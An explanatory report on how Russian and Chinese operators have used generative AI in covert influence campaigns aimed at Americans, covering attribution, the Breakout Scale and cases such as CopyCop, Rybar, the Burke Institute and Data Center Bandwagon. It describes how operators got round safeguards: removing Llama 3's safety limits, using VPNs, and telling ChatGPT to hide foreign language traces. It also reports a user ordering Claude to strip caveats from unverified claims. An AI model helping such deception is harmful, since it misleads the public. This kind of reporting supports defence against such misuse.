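# Foreign states' use of generative AI in influence operations against the United States, and the limits they place on their own citizens' access to it

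## What is an influence operation, and what does generative AI add to one?

An influence operation is an effort to shape opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. States ran such operations long before the internet. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. In recent years China, Russia and, to a lesser extent, Iran have used them to write, illustrate, plan and report on covert campaigns aimed at American opinion and elections. The same governments restrict, in different ways and degrees, which AI tools their own people may use and what those tools may produce.

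Influence operations now routinely use AI. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation it recorded worldwide in 2025, up from 41 the year before. EEAS does not present these incidents as a representative sample, and some of the rise, though probably not all, may come from analysts looking harder for AI.

### What counts as an influence operation

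Deception is central to an influence operation. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines covert influence operations in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, counting any coordinated activities that sway an audience for the influencer's benefit. That would include an honest advertising campaign, so the narrower definition is more useful here.

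It also separates influence operations from open state broadcasting. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, puts its own name on its programmes, so viewers can discount them. They can't do this if the same script appears on a website posing as a local American newspaper. Such a website is a front organisation, meaning a fake or secretly controlled outlet, think tank or expert group that hides an operation's origin. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. EEAS classed 9.5 per cent of the roughly 3,000 channels it encountered most often as openly official or state-controlled, and the rest as covert. But it calls most of the covert channels "state-aligned" and has not attributed them to anyone, and some of their owners may simply agree with Moscow or Beijing.

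Hacking, or breaking into computers, can happen with or without an influence operation. Vote tampering is distinct from both. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a declassified assessment by the US intelligence agencies, reserves "election interference" for attacks on the technical side of an election: registering voters, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. It uses "election influence" for open or covert attempts to sway voters, candidates or the political process. The agencies had no indication that any foreign actor tried to alter the technical side in 2020, but they judged with high confidence that Russia and Iran both ran influence campaigns. As part of Iran's campaign, operators emailed Democratic voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, and demanded that they vote for Donald Trump. Journalists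 often call all of this "interference", which makes influence campaigns sound like vote tampering.

### Before generative AI

Older influence operations depended on human staff. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg known as a troll farm, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media and stir up arguments. By the 2020 election, according to the National Intelligence Council, the company had set up short-lived troll farms using people in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria who did not know whom they were working for, probably because American companies and law enforcement kept shutting down its own personas. China's best-known network, Spamouflage, posted in bulk. Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed it in 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Its early posts were repetitive and often clumsy, and few real users responded. Both operations needed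 a steady supply of staff, and staff who could pass for locals were scarce.

### One operation, stage by stage

Investigators often break operations into steps. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a model of this kind to help them detect and disrupt malicious activity sooner. A simple version has six stages, and a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) illustrates most of them. The case concerns a campaign in Argentina on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. OpenAI connected part of the work to a for-hire actor in Pakistan and did not name a government, but state operators follow much the same steps.

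1. Choosing an audience. The campaign wanted Argentines to think better of Rudnev. OpenAI does not describe how the group did its homework, but an operator in another case asked ChatGPT about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon. A junior analyst would otherwise do that reading.
2. Building personas. Six Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets appeared within two days in October 2025. Here a model can replace a designer. In a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, one operator generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels.
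3. Making content. The group generated short articles on general Argentine news, translated pieces about Rudnev from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and produced batches of comments on them. This is where a model saves the most labour and language skill, since most of the users wrote their prompts in Russian. At least one article went online without the dashes that ChatGPT had put in it, presumably to make it look less like AI.
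4. Posting. Fake accounts commented on the group's own articles and, more oddly, under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, because the magazine had written unkindly about Rudnev. The instructions called for 20 posts a day from each account. A model helps least here, unless it writes code: a scam network, probably in Cambodia, asked ChatGPT how to connect its systems to OpenAI's models and update its website.
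5. Measuring. Someone has to find out what the accounts achieved, often in a language the managers cannot read. The operator with the dozen logos repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity.
6. Reporting to superiors. The Argentine campaign's instructions demanded daily updates. In a Chinese case, a user with links to law enforcement had ChatGPT polish periodic status reports. This is office work, and a model does it well.

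### What 1,000 comments cost

To see where generative AI saves time and money, suppose an operator wants 1,000 short comments, split evenly among English, Spanish and German. The prices and times are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The figures of seven comments per prompt and 20 posts a day per fake account come from OpenAI's cases.

- Staff cost $10 an hour.
- A human writer needs three minutes per comment, and each language needs its own writer.
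- With a model, one operator spends two minutes on each prompt, including a quick look at the result. The model's fee for the whole job is $1.
- Posting takes a minute per comment either way.
- A fake account costs $2. Finishing in a day takes 50 of them.

| Cost | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $500 (50 hours) | $48 (4.8 hours) |
| Model fee | none | $1 |
| Posting | $167 (16.7 hours) | $167 (16.7 hours) |
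| Accounts | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $767 | $316 |

Generative AI cuts the cost of writing by about 90 per cent, but the cost of the whole job by only about 59 per cent, because accounts and posting cost the same as before. A script that posts automatically would cut the total to $149. Such scripts are older than generative AI, though a model can now write one for an operator who cannot program. A small outfit may benefit more from no longer having to find Spanish and German writers than from any of these savings.

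None of this brings an operation readers. In one Russian case, OpenAI traced six tweets from a batch of seven to six different accounts on X. One tweet got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, probably mostly because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can see the prompts, connect accounts that behave alike, and ban them. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it privately, which keeps the prompts on the operator's own machine. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, are well-known examples of open-weight models.

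The Chinese user with the status reports shows the difference. OpenAI could read the reports because the user pasted them into ChatGPT. According to the reports, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI also had limited power to stop the operation. When the user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

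Operations that run open-weight models privately can still leave traces, since their posts are public and a rented server may keep records, but nobody outside can look up their prompts. The published cases therefore lean towards American hosted models, whose makers look for abuse and write about it. They must understate the use of open-weight models, by an amount that nobody outside the operations knows.

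### How attribution works

Attribution is a judgement about who ran an operation, made with a stated level of confidence. Smith and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes website registrations, internet addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence is how accounts act, such as whether dozens of them post the same text at the same moment. Contextual evidence includes the message's language, its timing and who gains from it. Any of these can come from open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence, and investigators rarely have all three sources.

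Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses the same scheme without the classified part, and describes the obstacles to attribution. Operators use VPNs, services that route traffic through another country to hide the user's location. Several governments may want the same outcome. Some run "false flag" efforts that imitate another country's. Generative AI makes attribution harder still, because it can correct the language mistakes that used to reveal foreign operators. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in August 2026 told ChatGPT to correct such mistakes. Their think tank's website, whose articles did not come from OpenAI's models, still referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

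Attributions also differ in how much they claim. According to Smith and colleagues, an investigator may be able to name only the country where the operators were based, or may also be able to name an organisation they belonged to, an organisation acting for a government, or the individuals and the authority behind them. "Originated in China" is the weakest kind of claim. A government can also encourage an operation, support it informally, coordinate it or order it, and each takes more evidence to show than the last. The evidence often supports only the weaker claims. EEAS attributed 29 per cent of its 2025 incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China, and left 65 per cent unattributed, although those showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

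The vocabulary of certainty has two scales, which are easy to confuse. One is likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets "likely" at 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" at 80 to 95 and "almost certain" at 95 to 99. The other scale is confidence, which describes the evidence behind a judgement:

- High confidence means good and consistent evidence from several sources, with few gaps.
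- Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information that lacks the quality or corroboration for more.
- Low confidence means fragmentary, poorly corroborated or doubtful information.

Confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood it describes. For example, anyone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive requires analysts to keep the two scales in separate sentences. It does not bind private companies, so when OpenAI writes that accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, the phrase need not mean 80 to 95 per cent.

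Judgments made with high confidence can also be wrong, and insiders can dispute them. The National Intelligence Council had high confidence that China did not try to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. The national intelligence officer for cyber disagreed, judging with moderate confidence that China took at least some steps against Trump.

### The Breakout Scale

Knowing who ran an operation says little about how far it got. In 2020 Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed six categories that investigators can apply from public evidence while an operation is still running:

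1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

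The scale tracks where material spreads, so a higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put the Rudnev campaign at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites in Argentina ran its articles, even though its typical Facebook post got single-digit engagement. It put the Russian operation whose tweet got 150,000 views in Category Three. Category Six also depends on content, since a call for violence qualifies whether or not anyone listens to it.

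A Breakout Scale rating also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour, which outsiders can seldom do. AI may worsen this trade-off. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations designed to go viral, but misses those that work through private conversations or by slowly joining a community. For example, a fake persona that befriended and persuaded 50 people one at a time would rate very low.

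### The puzzle at home

Some states that use generative AI on foreigners limit their own citizens' access to it. If these states find it useful enough to give to police and propagandists, why do they restrict it for everyone else?

"Limit" covers several different things. A government can block foreign chatbots, license domestic ones, dictate what they may say about politics, or punish people for what they look up and publish. It can also leave chatbots alone and close the platforms where people would share the results. EEAS reports that Russia has restricted WhatsApp, YouTube and Telegram and introduced fines for searching for "extremist" content online, though none of these measures is a rule about AI models. Companies also impose limits; OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, which is why the operators it caught in August 2026 were using VPNs.

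## How has Russia used generative AI against American audiences?

Russian operators have used generative AI mostly to write text, including comments for fake accounts, articles for fake local newspapers, advertising for a fake think tank and captions for state television. The documented cases run from a network of automated accounts that the US Justice Department broke up in July 2024 to ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had banned. Few of these operations targeted only Americans, and the one that OpenAI rated highest didn't target them at all.

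### The 2024 bot farm

In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. The accounts formed a bot farm, a network of automated fake profiles, and many posed as Americans. According to an FBI affidavit, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT led the development of the software from early 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a "private intelligence organisation" with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members used the accounts to spread pro-Russian posts. When a candidate for federal office posted about Ukraine, one of the fake Americans replied with a video of Vladimir Putin justifying the war.

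American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description of the software, Meliorator, at the same time. An operator picked a type of persona, and the program built a matching profile. It then opened an account using an email address on the operators' own domain, which let it collect X's confirmation codes without a human. The account could post, like and repost on instruction. Meliorator thus automated account creation and posting, the two costs that a text generator did not reduce in the worked example of 1,000 comments. The agencies called the network AI-enhanced, but they published far more about how it opened and hid accounts than about which AI models it used.

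This attribution is the most specific in these cases, covering an employer, a security service and the Kremlin's part in the funding. It comes from a sworn statement that a judge accepted as grounds for warrants. But a judge hears only the government's side at that stage, and the department announced no charges, so nobody has tested the evidence at a trial. X suspended the accounts. The department did not say how many people had seen their posts.

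OpenAI had described a cruder version of the same idea that May. KQED reported that a Russian network on Telegram used OpenAI's tools to debug a program that posted comments automatically and to write the comments, some of which were about American politics.

### CopyCop's fake local newspapers

In 2024, Recorded Future, an American cybersecurity company, gave the name CopyCop to a network of websites posing as news outlets, with titles such as DC Weekly and the Chicago Chronicle. The operators took articles from real outlets, had a language model rewrite them with a chosen political slant, and published them under invented bylines. Some published articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions on tone.

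Recorded Future attributes the CopyCop network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia, and believes he has help from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In a 2025 report, it counted at least 200 new sites since that March, many of them aimed at the United States, France and Canada. It also reported that CopyCop had moved from Western companies' hosted models to running versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, with the safety limits removed. Because the network no longer relies on those hosted models, investigators have to work from the published sites.

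On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the Treasury, the GRU paid for a private server to run AI tools and for the upkeep of at least 100 websites, and contributed to the rent on the flat where the server was kept. The Treasury published none of the intelligence behind this, but its account fits what Recorded Future found nine months later.

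Few people seem to read CopyCop's sites for their own sake. The sites are more useful as sources to cite, because they let Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group known for staged accusation videos, attribute a story to a "local newspaper." Posing as local news also distinguishes CopyCop from the Pravda network, which mostly republishes Russian state media in bulk.

However, a fake American newspaper full of AI-written articles is weak evidence of Russian involvement. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, describes about 70 fake news sites, some of them aimed at Americans, that published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic traced them to a digital advertising agency in France. It found no sign that any government was directing the work, and the sites changed their politics in a way that suggested they were serving paying customers.

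### The Rybar accounts

Rybar is a pro-Kremlin media brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Russian-language Telegram channel. In October 2024 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about it, alleging that it had run social media channels to stir up Americans over immigration in Texas. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, in a case it named "Fish Food", and that at least some of the accounts likely originated in Russia.

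Some of the accounts' output appeared openly under Rybar's name, and one user made promotional clips with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Other output was used deceptively. The main user requested batches of short comments in English, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection with Rybar. The tweet with more than 150,000 views came from one such batch. OpenAI matched another batch to posts by four Telegram accounts, two of which quoted the other two, so a reader would have seen what looked like a conversation between strangers, although one person had generated all of it.

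OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to those accounts. Rybar may own the accounts, or it may supply text to people who do. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to unnamed clients, including a network of accounts to amplify their messages. The user also had draft proposals for covert operations in Africa, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. The most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched any of the proposals.

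The comments spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet amplified them, so OpenAI put the operation at the top end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. It is less clear how much of the operation was meant for Americans, because OpenAI named no American target and the accounts appeared to come from several parts of the world. The reasons to think it was aimed at Americans are the language of the comments and the State Department's allegations about Rybar's earlier work.

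### The International Burke Institute

The think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 took much more effort to build. The International Burke Institute's website, registered in February 2025, gave a street address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed at least three experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writing for the Council, said that none of those three had heard of the institute.

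Most of the research was real work by other people. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were also credited to the wrong person. For instance, the institute took an article on migration governance from the Migration Policy Institute and credited it to an Australian professor of food science. Her name resembles that of one of the real authors, so someone may have looked up the wrong person.

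The institute used the copied work as cover for its own product, a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably. Reports based on the index attacked Western governments, especially those that had criticised Russia's war on Ukraine. Oddly for propaganda, the report on the United States ranked the country first in the world for sovereignty, apparently so that it could accuse Donald Trump of giving some away on a visit to Beijing.

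The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and used ChatGPT mainly to advertise these articles and reports, none of which OpenAI's models had generated. They had it write posts, mostly in English, for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that the authors were Russian. Some of the accounts used the Burke Institute's name and logo. Others looked like they belonged to ordinary people but posted little except the institute's articles. On Substack, the institute's account also replied to real users on many topics, usually asking them to follow its channel.

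The operators also had side projects. One generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The operator who made logos for a dozen Telegram channels also made the profile picture of "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet. That channel's description was in faulty English and offered readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

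Few people saw the typical post, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though those counts may include fake accounts and people outside the United States. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It considered the credible-looking institute more significant than the audience because the operators could use it later.

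OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia but did not name an agency or company behind them. It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences, but it could not tell how they were connected to the operators. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute's website, which OpenAI does not host and cannot take down, was still online after OpenAI banned the accounts.

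### Claude in the state newsrooms

Some Russian users of AI work for openly state-owned outlets. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed four accounts whose users produced copy for Russian state media. It had high confidence that their work reached several branches of Sputnik, the news agency RIA Novosti, and RT's English-language newsroom. Most of it was for audiences in Moldova, Latin America and Africa. An employee of one state-owned outlet, apparently RT, used Claude to produce tickers, screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines for live television, using material from Russian newswires, the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed that the result aired at least once.

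Anthropic treated the four accounts as an influence operation because their users passed claims through chains of outlets until the claims looked independently confirmed. A caption that RT broadcasts under its own name, by contrast, is open propaganda. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as fact. Even viewers who know what RT is could not know about that exchange.

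The effect on Americans is probably small, though nobody has measured it. Anthropic named no American audience for any of the four accounts. RT closed its American channel in March 2022, so Americans now come across its English programmes mostly online. The published material that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy, but Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' work had passed through Claude. Across all the influence operations in its report, it found that content reached the widest genuine audience when state media distributed it.

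### Dark Clark, a contrast from Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation that the company named "Dark Clark". The operation targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated it Category Five, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

The operation's best-documented hoax required little more than email. The operators say that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose followers massacred Poles during the Second World War. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence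 Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators told their superiors that some schools had sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed the press coverage but warned that these operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the photographs may not exist.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write those reports to superiors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign content. However, Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio clips, and that some of this material appeared online. Some of the false claims spread so widely that fact-checkers and officials publicly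 rebutted them.

Dark Clark's front, the Social Research Center, was also a research organisation, but unlike the Burke Institute, it did carry out research. It claimed to study India's relations with Latin America, and published more than 60 articles, many of them original. Using a fake persona called Mia Clark, the operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers seem not to have known that they were working for Russians.

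OpenAI found hints that Dark Clark was linked to Politology, a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group and financed the Internet Research Agency. Leaked documents that the journalism group Forbidden Stories published in February 2026 suggest that the SVR has since taken over Politology. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for stunts that others had already tied to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But the operators padded their reports, so their claims are weak evidence, and OpenAI did not confirm the link.

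Another Russian operation, which OpenAI called "No Bell", did better in Africa than the Burke Institute or Rybar cases did in English. A user who likely worked from Russia placed articles on African news websites under the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not appear to exist. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the point was to antagonise Trump's team. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four. Two cases are far too few to show that American news outlets are harder to fool than African ones.

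### What the model did, and what it didn't

Each company sees only what people do with its own models. The user behind "No Bell" also worked with Google's Gemini, and the accounts that posted Rybar's comments sometimes posted text that hadn't come from ChatGPT. So Dark Clark's operators may have used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork because they made their fakes with other tools.

Much of the work was clerical. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking user, whom it linked to Politology, was using Claude to manage the staff of a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also recommended which employees to keep and which to fire, based on scores for their articles.

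AI-generated images have played a smaller part than many people assume. A Russian operation known as Stop News once relied on them heavily. OpenAI reported that after it and Meta exposed the operation, the operators turned to text and to scripts for short news-style videos. The French government's agency for detecting foreign manipulation also noticed a steep drop in AI images.

The AI models in these cases did not give the operators an audience. Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's investigator for influence operations, told Michigan Public (2024) that operators can generate content but struggle if they can't put it in front of people in a way that seems credible. The Rybar tweets support his point, since one prompt produced them all and their view counts seem to have depended mostly on who posted them. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has seen a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations it has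 exposed. Operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

Using a hosted model also exposed some operators. OpenAI's investigation began with a few AI-generated social media posts and led to the Burke Institute. If other networks move to privately run models, as CopyCop did, fewer investigations will be able to start this way.

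### Russia's denials

The Russian government denies interfering in American politics. In November 2024, when US officials blamed Russia for a fake video about the election, its embassy in Washington called such accusations "malicious slander" invented for America's domestic political fights. RT's press office answered questions about the bot farm with a joke about how much Russians love farming. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government.

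These replies don't address the technical evidence, and Moscow would presumably deny the operations whether or not it ran them. Outsiders can read the affidavit the Justice Department published and compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals, but they can't check much of the other evidence. They mostly have to trust a company's reading of its own logs for the most important step, which is linking a ChatGPT or Claude account to an operator in Russia.

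## How has China used generative AI against American audiences?

Chinese operators have used generative AI mainly to write short comments, draw cartoons and create fake American personas to post them. Most of the campaigns that investigators have traced to public posts got very little attention. Evidence of a much larger effort comes from internal status reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement pasted into ChatGPT, and from internal files leaked from a Beijing company with data on American politicians. Outsiders have confirmed only parts of each set of documents.

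### Spamouflage and networks that resemble it

In 2022, Spamouflage, the Chinese network known for posting in bulk, used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a company that planned to process industrially important metals called rare earths in Texas. FDD (2026), an American think tank, reports that Chinese operators posed as Texans to stir up opposition.

Spamouflage's operators were using ChatGPT by May 2024, when OpenAI first reported this. Later activity resembling the network's included AI-generated images. In October 2025, an account on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, posted five cartoons, some mocking Sanae Takaichi. The site listed four of the five as AI-generated. OpenAI did not think its models had made the cartoons.

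It is hard to tell how much of this later activity is Spamouflage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Chinese network called "Nine-emdash Line" that behaved somewhat like Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical links between them. The network wrote mostly about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong, and less about the United States, where its topics included the fentanyl crisis. It also asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge around #MyImmigrantStory, a hashtag real people had used for years, and had it write a script and recommend music for a post that did appear on TikTok.

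### Uncle Spam and Sneer Review

OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* report, from June 2025, describes "Uncle Spam", an operation aimed at Americans. The operators had ChatGPT write comments for and against tariffs, often in the same session, and posted them on X and Bluesky under different names. They also generated logos for fictitious groups of US veterans opposed to the Trump administration, such as "Veterans for Justice".

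OpenAI thought the aim was probably to exploit existing divisions rather than promote an ideology. That explanation fits the tariff comments better than the veterans, who took only one side.

Meta gave OpenAI the lead on this group, which Meta had first exposed in 2022. At that time, the group tended to post during the Chinese working day, when it was the middle of the night in the United States. The operators now asked ChatGPT for the best times to post, code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and advice on working out people's affiliations from the data. But most of their posts on X received few or no likes, and OpenAI rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

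Another operation in the same report, "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write whole conversations. On one TikTok post about the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, ChatGPT had generated the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. Some comments praised the closure and others criticised it. Some that seemed to support Trump's aid cuts also attacked his trade policy, arguing that America had to cut aid because tariffs had caused so much hardship.

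Sneer Review appeared to get more engagement than Uncle Spam. Its main account on X typically got around 10,000 views per tweet, and its two TikTok videos got 25,000 likes between them. But the operators were faking engagement, generating 220 comments for a video about a Pakistani activist on which TikTok displayed 199 comments in total. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three, or lower if the views and likes weren't real. One user told ChatGPT they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this.

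A third Chinese network in the June 2025 report was closer to espionage. Its operators posed as journalists and consultants in Europe and Turkey, and translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy. They also polished letters to a US senator about a nomination. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the letters or took the money.

### Data Center Bandwagon

In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two campaigns related to its own business. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls one of them "Data Center Bandwagon". This campaign blamed AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. OpenAI judged that its operators were likely a social media team at an unnamed private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level governments.

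Chinese authorities often hire companies for such work. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), the Communist Party decided that its own institutions lacked the capacity to control online discussion, and for-profit firms now supply tools and services for censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

The campaign focused mainly on an obscure subject, the auctions that PJM, which runs the power grid in part of the eastern United States, holds to pay power plants for being available in future years. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that the auction for 2027/2028 reached its price cap and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. The campaign's operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the auction prices, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and for comments arguing that data centres were pushing up demand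 and that ordinary households would pay for it. Accounts on X posted the results next to links to genuine news stories.

Much of this material was based on real news, but the accounts were deceptive. Their operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds while writing their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

The same team also targeted Chinese people living abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The operators also drafted messages to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, encouraging him or her to talk about America's failures. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the country, including students, mothers and clerks. If this had worked, the criticism would have come from a real person with an audience. OpenAI had apparently not seen this tactic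 before.

The team's plans were more ambitious than its results. The operators had ChatGPT polish a report in which they discussed building trustworthy Facebook personas with posts about daily life, combining ordinary posts with paid advertising, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed the others. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

In late August 2026, X announced it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said 200 of them were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", as quoted in TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January,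 and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so X was probably describing the same campaign. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the start of September, according to Stan.

### Tech and Tariffs

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy. Its operators wanted cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping or imagery of China. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) describes cartoons in which Trump swings a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future" and saws apart a ladder while standing on it. The accompanying comments accused the United States of trying to dominate AI, 5G and other industries.

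The operators also targeted audiences other than Americans, requesting text in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. They generated large batches of comments in Chinese, some of which harassed dissidents or repeated antisemitic claims about "Jewish capital".

The operators' language suggested a connection to the police. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risk to public opinion from protests, petitioners and police incidents, and one called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. They also asked it to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely served the Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution their operators belonged to.

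OpenAI also connected the campaign to a rumour about itself. From late 2025, accounts on X claimed that leaks of their ChatGPT data had damaged their lives. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. Its models had apparently not written these posts, so the connection rests on the accounts' behaviour. The accounts reposted Tech and Tariffs material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. The accounts that quoted it were all new, with few or no followers, and X suspended them for its own reasons. This is decent evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who was in charge.

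OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs Category One. It found no sign that the rumour spread beyond X or that any real account with a large following repeated it.

### OpenAI's commercial stake

OpenAI needs data centres, so it may benefit if Americans come to see opposition to them as foreign. The technology site TechSpot raised this objection when it covered the June report. It also pointed out that OpenAI described accounts as "claiming" that electricity prices were rising, even though Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267 per cent near data centres.

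OpenAI published its findings during a dispute over whether foreign influence was behind some of the opposition to US data centers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had blamed some of the opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money". Representative Brett Guthrie asked the administration for a briefing on Chinese influence, and Senator Tom Cotton, according to FDD, asked the Justice Department to investigate. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the report to fuel such claims further.

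NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found little evidence for those claims and noted that many of the wealthy people promoting them had money in AI. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, said that two local groups were working for the Chinese government. According to an employee of one of the groups, Alliance for a Better Utah, he claimed that millions of dollars were flowing from the Communist Party. The group's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years. Both groups deny the accusation.

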